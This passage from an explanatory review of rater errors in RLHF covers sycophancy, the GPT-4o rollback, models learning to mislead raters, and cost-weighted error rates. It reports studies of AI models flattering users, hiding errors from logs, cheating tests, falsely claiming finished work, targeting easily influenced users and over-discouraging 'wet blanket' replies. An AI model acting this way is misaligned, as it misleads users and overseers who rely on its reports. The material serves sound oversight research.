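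Even if the conjecture is right, independent raters won't solve the whole problem. The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment were independent and still sometimes chose responses that agreed with the user.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT collect ratings from the people who wrote the prompts. In April 2025, OpenAI gave these ratings a larger role in training GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the updated version within days.

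OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was brief and came out on 29 April. In it, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, which had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous".

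The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. It describes a model that went beyond flattery to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

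Suppose, for example, that the main reward scores corrections 0.5 points above agreement, while user ratings score agreement 0.8 points above corrections. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, corrections stay ahead by 0.24 points. At 40%, agreement is ahead by 0.02 points, and training makes the model more sycophantic. A developer who raised the weight of user ratings in small steps might see nothing wrong until agreement scored higher.

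Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and several were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, its other tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

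The user trial was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, the same kind of judgement that had helped to cause the problem. A model that has learned to please users will score well on these measures.

The episode fits Shapira and colleagues' theory but doesn't confirm it. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It didn't publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward.

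### How much sycophancy comes from ratings?

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that people have blamed raters too much. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for agreeable answers was weak overall and often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user's factual claim was correct. In all three datasets, the two answers in a pair were most often equally agreeable.

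The preference for agreement in the data is weak, but its effects may not be. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, it won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, almost the same as the 60% in the worked example. Much of this preference is justified, because it includes cases where the user was right. But a reward model that can't distinguish those cases from the rest may learn to reward agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also raise this risk, but they didn't test it by training models on the human data.

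Researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an AI judge in place of human raters. Another language model wrote the judge's grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy, with no mention of sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" nevertheless favoured answers that avoided correcting users who were factually wrong. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained to show the opposite values. The difference was only 0.3 points after ten steps. The researchers had picked 20 values that were likely to cause trouble, and with randomly chosen values the effect went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that kindly worded instructions can encourage sycophancy, but it doesn't show how often they do.

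The more direct challenge comes from Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models. The table shows scores just before and just after preference training, in per cent, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy:

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a right answer when challenged | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
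| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in another four. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. On the opinion test, the models sided with the user about 72% of the time before they had learned to follow instructions. On the advice test, the largest increase came from imitating example answers, the first step of the process described at the start. Sharma and colleagues had also noticed that Claude 2 was sycophantic before reinforcement learning.

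These results rule out the simple explanation that raters make an honest model flatter users. They are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory, which concerns the change from the starting model and allows flattery to increase or decrease. They don't show what thumbs-up ratings did to GPT-4o, since the three models are small and their developers used direct preference optimisation or a close variant.

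Counting only increases in sycophancy also understates the harm from bad ratings, because preference training is supposed to correct faults left over from earlier stages. Suppose a model agrees with false beliefs 75% of the time. If raters preferred corrections 80% of the time, training at a pressure of just 1 would reduce that rate to 43%. If they preferred the sycophantic answer half the time, they would add no sycophancy, but the rate would stay at 75%.

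### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Sycophancy rates now vary widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, ranging from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, with messages written to invite inappropriate agreement. The models' sycophancy rates were between 0.18% and 47.88%. The average rate was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

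Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the average rate by 7 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A rater who sees only the message and the answer can't tell that a profile has influenced the model. OpenAI had also noticed that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse.

Longer conversations are still a problem for leading models. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user put pressure on eight widely used models over five messages per conversation. They scored sycophancy separately from whether the model acknowledged the user's feelings. Under sustained pressure the models tended to give in, and when told to put accuracy first, they became cold and dismissive. The researchers had favoured scenarios that another model had already failed,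 so models should do better in ordinary conversations.

Anthropic reported a milder version of the same trade-off for Claude Sonnet 5 in 2026. Sycophancy was much lower than in Sonnet 4.6, but "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging or moralising, were slightly more common.

Raters could easily make this trade-off worse. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of a user who believes the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for saying so. A good reply says that the earth is round and is kind about the humiliation. A rater checking for sycophancy might mistake the kindness for agreement and mark the reply down, which would be a false rejection. If raters do this often, the model will learn to leave the kindness out.

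## Errors the rater cannot see, and the reward for deception

A rater who reads a reply to a flat-earther knows that the earth is round. On harder questions, raters can check only part of what matters. They may run a few tests on a program without finding out whether it works in every case. False approvals then come from errors that raters cannot detect, and training tends to make these errors a larger share of the model's remaining mistakes.

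Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, 20% contain an error raters would spot, and 10% contain an error they can't see. Raters give 1 to an answer that looks right and 0 to one with a visible error. The middle column below shows the results of the formula for the trained policy with τ = 0.25. The last column shows the results if answers with hidden errors look slightly better than right ones and get 1.5.

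| | Before training | Hidden errors look as good as right answers | Hidden errors look better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70% | 87.1% | 48.5% |
| Visible error | 20% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Hidden error | 10% | 12.4% | 51.2% |
| Share of wrong answers that raters approve | 33% | 96% | 99.5% |

In the middle column, training has improved the model by cutting wrong answers from 30% of the total to 13%. But raters approve 96% of the remaining wrong answers, because training has removed the ones they could catch. A rise in false approvals doesn't show that a model has got worse, so an experiment also has to measure how often the answers are right. In the last column the model has got worse, because a hidden error is now rewarded more than a right answer.

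### Raters' accuracy before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured both things with human raters. In the question-answering task, Llama-2-7B was given a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. Raters had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked, during which they could write and run their own tests. The 35 question-answering raters were experienced readers, and the ten programming raters were students who knew Python. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

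The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they imitated what raters do. Raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

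The easy tests imitated the raters closely. Their correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one rater and another. The full set of tests, about 34 per problem, had a correlation of only 0.49 with the raters' verdicts, so the raters' judgements followed the easy tests more closely than actual correctness.

Wen and colleagues compared each model before and after training on four measures:

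- **Correctness** is the share of outputs that are right according to the answer key or the full set of tests.
- **Human approval** is the share that raters think are right, meaning that they put their confidence above 50%.
- **The evaluation error rate** is the share of raters' verdicts that are wrong.
- **The false-approval rate** is the share of wrong outputs that raters think are right. It covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

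| | Questions, reward from similar ratings | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Human approval | Up 6.0 points | Up 9.4 points | Up 14.3 points |
| Evaluation error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose although the models had barely improved. In the first column, the raters ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

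In the three set-ups, between 71% and 90% of raters made more mistakes after the model was trained than before, so the change doesn't come from a few gullible raters. The raters didn't try less hard either, since those checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. The programming result is the least certain statistically, with a p-value of 0.049. When Wen and colleagues trained models on a reward for true correctness, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled raters far less often.

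### The dispute over the set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the question-answering experiments and found two faults. The training software cut each passage to about 480 tokens (words or parts of words), roughly a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened passages, rated 86–89% of them as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage at all, so they could not reward an answer for being correct.

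A model in that position can raise its reward only by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward, the trained model chose one fixed option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, which they also asked to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They report that in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

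In their summary, Chandna and colleagues blame the missing text for all of the "reward hacking", their term for reward rising while accuracy falls. One of their own tests doesn't support this. When they kept the newer model and the new prompts but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the reward hacking did not return. So the change of model or prompts must also have mattered, but they had too little computing power to find out which.

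Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed rewards were deliberate, because the reward model was meant to imitate real raters, who can't check a long article in the time they have. They added that many companies still shorten texts during training. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentioned these choices, although it described its method as standard.

The rerun covered only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. The measurements of the raters' mistakes therefore still stand, but the rerun greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF would produce those mistakes. The programming result is less affected. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. Their successful rerun also supports the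 idea of the gap, since training improved accuracy once the reward model had access to what made an answer right.

### Training on users who are easily influenced

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can teach models to mislead, and consider user feedback more dangerous than feedback from paid raters. Carroll had already helped lead an experiment on user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

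When all the simulated users could be influenced to approve harmful replies, the model learned to give such replies within a few rounds of training. In one of the four settings, which resembled conversations with a therapist, the researchers then made only some of the users easy to influence. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from background information and treated them differently, while behaving appropriately with the other 98%.

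Training on user approval can reward a model for targeting even a small group of influenceable users. Suppose 2% of users are influenceable and approve only of the harmful reply, while everyone else approves only of the good one. A model that always gives the good reply gets 98% approval, and one that always gives the harmful reply gets 2%. A model that can tell the users apart and gives each group the reply it prefers gets 100%. The majority's honest ratings don't discourage this behaviour, because the majority never sees the harmful replies.

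Auditors may also miss it. If 2% of users are influenceable, an auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none that involve such a user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to distinguish the model trained with 2% influenceable users from the original.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In one setting, however, the trained model replaced an obvious fault with a subtler one that the filter missed.

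The users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how many real people would give such ratings, but it does show that the number need not be large. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are safer in one respect, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it. It can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters, such as the dislike of hedging.

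### Does rewarded cheating spread?

A model that learns to mislead people in one situation may also do it in others. Williams and colleagues found that the harmful behaviours consistently carried over to similar settings, and often to quite different ones. One of two other 2024 studies they mention found that cheating learned on some tasks carried over to others. The other tried to lead models step by step from sycophancy to tampering with their own reward, which they did only very rarely.

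Training also affected how the models explained themselves. Williams and colleagues let one trained model write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done during training. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. This finding comes from an informal reading of examples, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. But a developer checking the reasoning for problems might have found only reassuring explanations.

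More recent models still cheat on some tasks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, cite the developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, because an honest model can only report failure.

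These rates don't show that cheating spread from one kind of task to another. The models could have learned it from weak tests on similar coding problems, from human ratings, or from text they imitated. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train two copies of a model, reward cheating in only one, and compare the two on unrelated tasks.

### When the reward follows the rater's belief

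The experiments above used small models or simple tests. Arguments about more capable models rely more on theory. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse a rater who sees only part of what an AI agent did. The rater considers what could have happened and judges the agent's work by

apparent value = Σ (rater's probability for each possible course of events × its true value)

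With enough comparisons, RLHF learns this apparent value and trains the agent to maximise it.

In their main example, an agent has installed a driver, worth 1 point, and can now try to install a second program. Success adds 10 points and failure costs 5. A failure that the agent keeps out of the log costs 6, because the user would want to know about it. The rater reads only the log. If it doesn't mention the second program, the agent may have stopped after the driver, or it may have failed with error messages switched off. Here are the values of the agent's three options in two cases:

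| What the agent does | Case 1: true value | Case 1: apparent value | Case 2: true value | Case 2: apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries, with errors logged | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries, with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In case 1, the installation works half the time, and a rater who sees a silent log thinks there is a 50% chance that it hides a failure. If the agent hides errors, half of its attempts succeed and are worth 11 points each. The other half leave a silent log, which the rater values at −2, halfway between stopping (1) and a hidden failure (−5). By the rater's values, the average is 4.5 points per attempt, but the true average is 3.0. Hiding errors looks like the best option to the rater, so RLHF selects it.

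Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that a policy looks better to the rater than the truly best policy does and makes the rater overestimate its work by more. The definition doesn't refer to the agent's intentions. In this example, the agent benefits from hiding errors unless the rater thinks there is more than a five-in-six chance that a silent log hides a failure.

Telling raters to distrust everything they can't verify can cause a different problem. In case 2, the installation works only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the driver. But the rater is now 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure, and values such a log at −4.4. The agent gets a better rating by attempting an installation that will probably fail, with errors logged, to show that it has nothing to hide. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. It begins with a false rejection,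 because the rater marks down the right decision.

Lang and colleagues prove that if what the rater sees depends only on what happened, and RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly the best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. The theorem excludes cases where a truly best policy also looks best. The proof assumes unlimited data and a rater who follows the Bradley–Terry formula. Real raters are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues don't expect this to reduce the problem.

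Telling the learning algorithm what the rater could see solves only part of the problem. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the algorithm can't learn from the ratings how much the rater would value each outcome. In simulations of case 1, an algorithm that correctly modelled the rater's view still chose to hide errors.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the rater

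Raters could avoid this problem if they could ask the AI what happened and trust the answer. But the AI would first have to learn to answer truthfully, and human ratings might teach it something else. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why, using the example of an AI that guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose pictures look best. Under some plans, the camera might still show a perfect picture of the diamond after a thief has taken it.

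The developers add a "reporter", a part of the AI that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", and train it on people's answers. The argument that this could fail has five premises:

1. To predict the pictures accurately, the AI sometimes has to work out facts that the pictures don't show, such as that someone has tampered with the camera.
2. People write the training answers from what they can see, so the answers record what people believe.
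3. Training favours the reporter that reproduces these answers most accurately.
4. At least two kinds of reporter are possible. A "direct translator" puts what the AI has worked out into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after seeing the same pictures.
5. The two give the same answer whenever people are right. When people make a predictable mistake, only the human simulator reproduces it.

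Every systematic error in the training answers favours the human simulator. If 200 of 10,000 answers contain such errors, a perfect direct translator matches 98% of the answers and a perfect human simulator matches all of them. Random errors don't have this effect, because neither reporter can predict them.

Even if every training answer were correct, both reporters would match them all, so the score would not favor either one. They would differ only later, when the AI's plans became too complicated for people to judge.

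One reply is that training might find the direct translator anyway. The AI already represents what is happening, and translating that may be simpler than modelling how a person would reason about the pictures. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, but they want a method that works in every case they can imagine. They consider several ways of favouring the direct translator and argue that each could still fail. Their argument shows that training could produce the human simulator, but not how likely this is. They also assume for simplicity that both the AI and people reason with a Bayesian network, which real models don't.

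A more practical reply is to install more cameras and employ more careful raters. That would shrink the gap, and Christiano and colleagues recommend it as a precaution. They don't want to rely on it, because people would have to keep adding sensors to stay ahead of an AI searching for plans that fool them.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal, which earned an honourable mention in a contest for solutions. It compares two situations that look identical on camera, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, because it considers only what a person would see. Developers could therefore reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. However, a reporter could still earn the reward without answering truthfully, by varying its answers according to some other hidden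 fact.

The argument bears on RLHF directly, because a reward model is itself a kind of human simulator.

### Errors in AI-written safety research

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply similar reasoning to a plan that many researchers favour, in which AI agents would do a growing share of the research on making the next generation of AI safe. This research would lead to an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next model is to be covertly pursuing its own goals. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, published in May 2026, argues that the assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

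Much of this research consists of what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. These tasks have no clear standard of success, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. An example is deciding what a test on a small model implies about a much larger one. If developers train agents on people's approval of such work, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss, as in the table at the start of this section.

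Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect an agent's mistakes to be harder to find than a human researcher's. Some may be unlike any mistake a person would make, so reviewers won't think to look for them. Agents also produce more work than people can read carefully, and may eventually use arguments that no person can follow.

Even sound papers can together support a false conclusion. Ten studies that each suggest a model is safe would be strong evidence if they were independent. But if the same AI wrote all ten, they may share an assumption that nobody has noticed. By the formula used earlier for raters' votes, ten studies with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones.

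In AI safety, the test that exposes a false approval might be the release of a dangerous model. It may therefore be unsafe to rely on the usual answer, that science corrects itself because later work exposes earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues agree that science does correct itself where researchers can test their ideas quickly.

They see two possible solutions but consider neither ready. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over to the rest, but they would have trouble checking whether it had. Developers could also break hard judgements into easier ones, possibly with help from other AI systems. But some of the smaller judgements would still be difficult, and existing methods don't provide a way to combine answers that share the same uncertainties.

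No experiment has yet compared hidden errors in AI-written and human-written safety research in the way this argument requires. Bowkis and colleagues note that many errors in current AI research are fairly easy to catch, and suggest ways to study the harder ones. Researchers could give agents a finished project whose results came out after the agents' training data ended, so that the researchers know the right conclusions but the agents don't. They could also ask non-specialists to review work that specialists can judge reliably, and count the mistakes that only the specialists find.

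## Putting a cost on each kind of error

The harm from a wrong rating depends on how people use the trained model's answers. A confident falsehood does users little harm if they check it, but it may do them a lot of harm if they act on it. Several experiments measuring how people respond to misplaced confidence and needless doubt give a rough idea of which rating errors deserve the most weight.

### What misplaced confidence costs users

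Zhou and colleagues used an interactive version of their trivia game to test how well players recover from an AI's mistakes. Players saw a question about an obscure capital city and an answer from an AI agent called Marvin. They could rely on the answer, gaining a point if it was right and losing a point if it was wrong, or say they would look it up, which scored nothing. The game lasted 50 rounds, with feedback after each one, and half of Marvin's answers were wrong.

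In one version, Marvin sounded confident when it was right and hedged when it was wrong, and players made the correct choice 97% of the time. In two other versions, Marvin used the wrong tone for five of the first 20 answers and the right tone for the last 30. This table shows how often players chose correctly:

| Marvin's early mistakes | While the mistakes were appearing | In the later rounds |
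|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers that sounded certain | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers that sounded doubtful | 66% | 98% |

Needless doubt did more damage than false confidence at first, but players fully recovered only from the needless doubt. The scoring can't explain the difference, because players end up one point worse off whether they rely on a wrong answer or look up a right one.

Most of the lasting damage may have come from distrust. Players who had seen the confident falsehoods relied on 9% of Marvin's hedged answers, all of which were wrong. If that rate held in the later rounds, and half the answers in those rounds were right, the players must also have rejected about 19% of the right answers. A confident falsehood can therefore hurt users when they believe it and again when it makes them doubt a good answer.

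*Learning to Trust* (2026) supports this explanation. It estimates a learning rate, which measures how much a single result changes someone's trust in an AI. When the AI was overconfident, the rate was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one, so people lost trust faster than they gained it.

The trivia result needs repeating on a larger scale. Each version had only 25 players, all in the United States, and Zhou and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring fifth to exclude people who weren't trying.

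### What a badly placed hedge costs

Even if false confidence does lasting harm, raters can't safely reward every hedge. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows why with an experiment. The researchers recorded a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI places it on a board the person can't see. They then showed 210 people the recordings and asked whether they would accept each move. The AI had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time.

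| What the AI's message contained | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The original message | 79% | 78% |
| A precise description of the piece as well | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges where the AI was unsure | 60% | 50% |

To produce the third row, the researchers had to know which moves were wrong. Acceptance of the moves they hedged fell from 59% to 34%. In the fourth row, they hedged moves according to the AI's own uncertainty, and 13 of the 42 hedged moves were right. Acceptance of those 13 fell from 87% to 49%. False alarms therefore reduced acceptance of good moves at least as much as justified hedges reduced acceptance of bad ones, though 13 moves are too few for a precise estimate.

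From the table, we can estimate that the AI's own hedges would lead people to accept about 4 fewer wrong moves in every 100 than the description alone would, and to refuse about 7 more right ones. The hedges therefore help only if accepting a wrong move is more than about 1.5 times as bad as refusing a right one. The differences behind this estimate weren't statistically significant, so the 1.5 figure is only an illustration. But a rater who rewards hedges without considering whether the answer is right will push a model towards the fourth row.

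### When people resist the AI

Sycophancy can also harm users less than its critics expect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot for a few minutes.

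The chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, it moved people with opposing leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. It also made people slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to the chatbot's useful information outweighing its flattery. Of the 249 researchers they asked to predict the result, 82.3% expected the chatbot to drive people further apart, which suggests that error weights should not be set by expert intuition alone.

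Raters may still do harm when they favour agreement. To find the cost of a rating error, we need to compare a more sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one, because comparing a sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot shows only whether the chatbot is worth using. Conlon and Schwardmann made both comparisons and found that the extra sycophancy weakened the chatbot's moderating effect. Their results are averages over fairly ordinary decisions, so they provide little evidence about someone in a crisis whose chatbot encourages a dangerous plan.

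People sometimes make the opposite mistake and reject an AI that is right. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to decide whether written statements were true, with help from a fictitious AI lie detector. The more confidently the AI accused someone of lying, the further people moved away from its verdict. One version of the AI was right 89% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.90 for telling lies from true statements. People who saw its verdicts reached only 0.76, so they would have done better by copying it.

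Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overrated their own ability to spot lies and were also reluctant to accuse anyone falsely. If the second suggestion is correct, they were already weighting errors by cost, treating a false accusation as worse than a missed lie.

Ignoring good advice may be more common than following bad advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams failed to adopt correct AI advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and switched to a wrong answer in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. If the two situations came up equally often, following bad advice would have to do about 2.3 times as much harm per error as ignoring good advice to do more harm overall. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that following bad advice is usually the more harmful error in healthcare, because someone who acts on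 a wrong answer may give a patient the wrong dose.

### When should a rater approve an answer?

Suppose a rater thinks an answer has a probability *p* of being bad. If they approve it, the expected cost is *p* times the cost of a false approval. If they reject it, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false rejection. Approving is the better choice when

*p* × (cost of false approval) < (1 − *p*) × (cost of false rejection)

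which rearranges to

*p* < (cost of false rejection) / (cost of false approval + cost of false rejection)

If both errors are equally serious, the rater should approve any answer that is more likely to be good than bad. If a false approval is nine times as serious as a false rejection, the rater should approve only when the chance of a bad answer is below 10%. If it is 99 times as serious, the chance must be below 1%. The same reasoning determines how confident a model should be before it answers a question.

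The rule can also favour leniency. If a false rejection costs four times as much as a false approval, the rater should approve an answer unless it is more than 80% likely to be bad. This threshold might suit a brainstorming tool, where users can easily ignore a poor suggestion but never see a good one that a filter has removed.

The rater who had never heard of Kalai might have thought there was a 40% chance that "3 July" was wrong. They should approve the answer if the two kinds of error are equally costly, but reject it if a false approval is more than 1.5 times as costly as a false rejection.

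The rule works only if the rater's estimate of *p* is reasonable, because the weights set how careful raters should be but don't help them recognise a bad answer. A rater misled by a confident tone might give a false date a 5% chance of being wrong, and would then approve it even with the limit at 10%.

### Two raters and a change in the base rate

Two raters each judge the same 100 bad answers and 100 good ones:

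| | False approvals | False rejections | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5 | 25 | 85% |
| Rater B | 20 | 4 | 88% |

Rater B is more accurate. But if a false approval costs *k* times as much as a false rejection, Rater A's errors cost 5*k* + 25 and Rater B's cost 20*k* + 4. The two totals are equal when *k* is 1.4, and above that Rater A is the better choice. A developer who thinks a false approval is twice as bad as a false rejection should therefore prefer Rater A, despite the lower accuracy.

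The comparison changes if bad answers are rarer. If only 5% of answers are bad and each rater keeps the same error rates, 1,000 answers include 50 bad ones and 950 good ones. Rater A now makes 2.5 false approvals and 237.5 false rejections on average, while Rater B makes 10 and 38. Choosing Rater A avoids 7.5 false approvals but adds 199.5 false rejections, so Rater A is the better choice only if a false approval costs more than 26.6 times (199.5/7.5) as much as a false rejection.

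For these two raters, the break-even weight is always 1.4 times the ratio of good answers to bad ones, so it is about 139 when 1% of answers are bad. The share of bad answers is called the base rate. Because the break-even weight depends on it, the rater that does better on a test set of half bad answers may be the wrong one for a product where few answers are bad.

Youden's J, the measure introduced earlier for verifiers, doesn't avoid this problem. It is 0.70 for Rater A and 0.76 for Rater B at any base rate. Because it gives equal weight to the two error *rates*, it counts each false approval as much as 19 false rejections when 5% of answers are bad, and as much as 99 when 1% are bad. A developer who ranks raters by J is adopting these weights, perhaps without realising it.

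As a model improves, its bad answers become rarer, which may favour lenient raters if their false approval rates stay the same. But the errors that remain after training are mostly ones that raters can't see, so the developer will have to measure those rates again on the new model's answers.

### Severity weights in translation and medicine

Researchers who evaluate translations have used error weights for years. Under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a reviewer marks each error in a translation and labels its severity, and each severity level has a fixed weight. *LQM* (2026) uses 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. It then calculates

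score = 100 × (1 − total weight / number of words)

with a minimum of zero. A 100-word translation with ten minor errors scores 90, while one with a single critical error scores 75. Counting errors would rank them the other way round.

These weights apply to mistakes in the translation, but they could also apply to those of a rater. A rater would lose 25 points for missing a critical error and 1 point for marking a minor error where there was none.

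Researchers still disagree about how much weight to give each kind of error. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of translation reviewers, considered weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and used 5. It gave 0.1 to a minor punctuation mistake and 25 to a passage too garbled to mark up. It dropped the "critical" level because the definition often depends on context and reviewers would have found it hard to tell apart from "major". *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) follows guidelines that grade errors from 1 to 4 by their effect on the reader, and adds up the grades, so an error that misleads the reader counts only as much as three slight changes of wording.

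The choice of weights can decide which translation ranks higher. Suppose one translation has six minor errors, each with a weight of 1, and another has one major error. The second translation is better if a major error has a weight of 5, and the first is better if it has a weight of 10. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) tested how stable the rankings were under four sets of weights. The standard set of 1, 5 and 10 had a rank correlation of only 0.27, where 1 would mean an identical order, and the other three had about 0.05.

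A medical benchmark comes closer to what human feedback needs, because it rates both kinds of error by the harm they could do. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) collected 4,249 actions that a doctor might take in 100 real but disguised cases. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A 9 means that leaving the action out could do severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could. Ratings of 2 and 8 stand for moderate harm, 3 and 7 for mild harm, and the middle of the scale for actions that a doctor could reasonably take or leave out. The benchmark therefore penalizes an AI on the same scale for recommending a harmful action and for omitting a vital one.

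### Weighting errors by their effect on training

A severity weight measures the harm from one bad answer. To find the cost of a rating error, a developer also needs to know how many more bad answers the trained model will give because of it:

cost of a rating error = extra bad answers after training × harm per answer

If raters habitually approve dates that are stated confidently, the model might give 1,000 more wrong dates, each doing 1 unit of harm. If raters make a mistake about a rare drug, the model might give only five more wrong doses, each doing 100 units of harm. Multiplying the number of errors by the harm from each gives 1,000 units for the dates and 500 for the doses.

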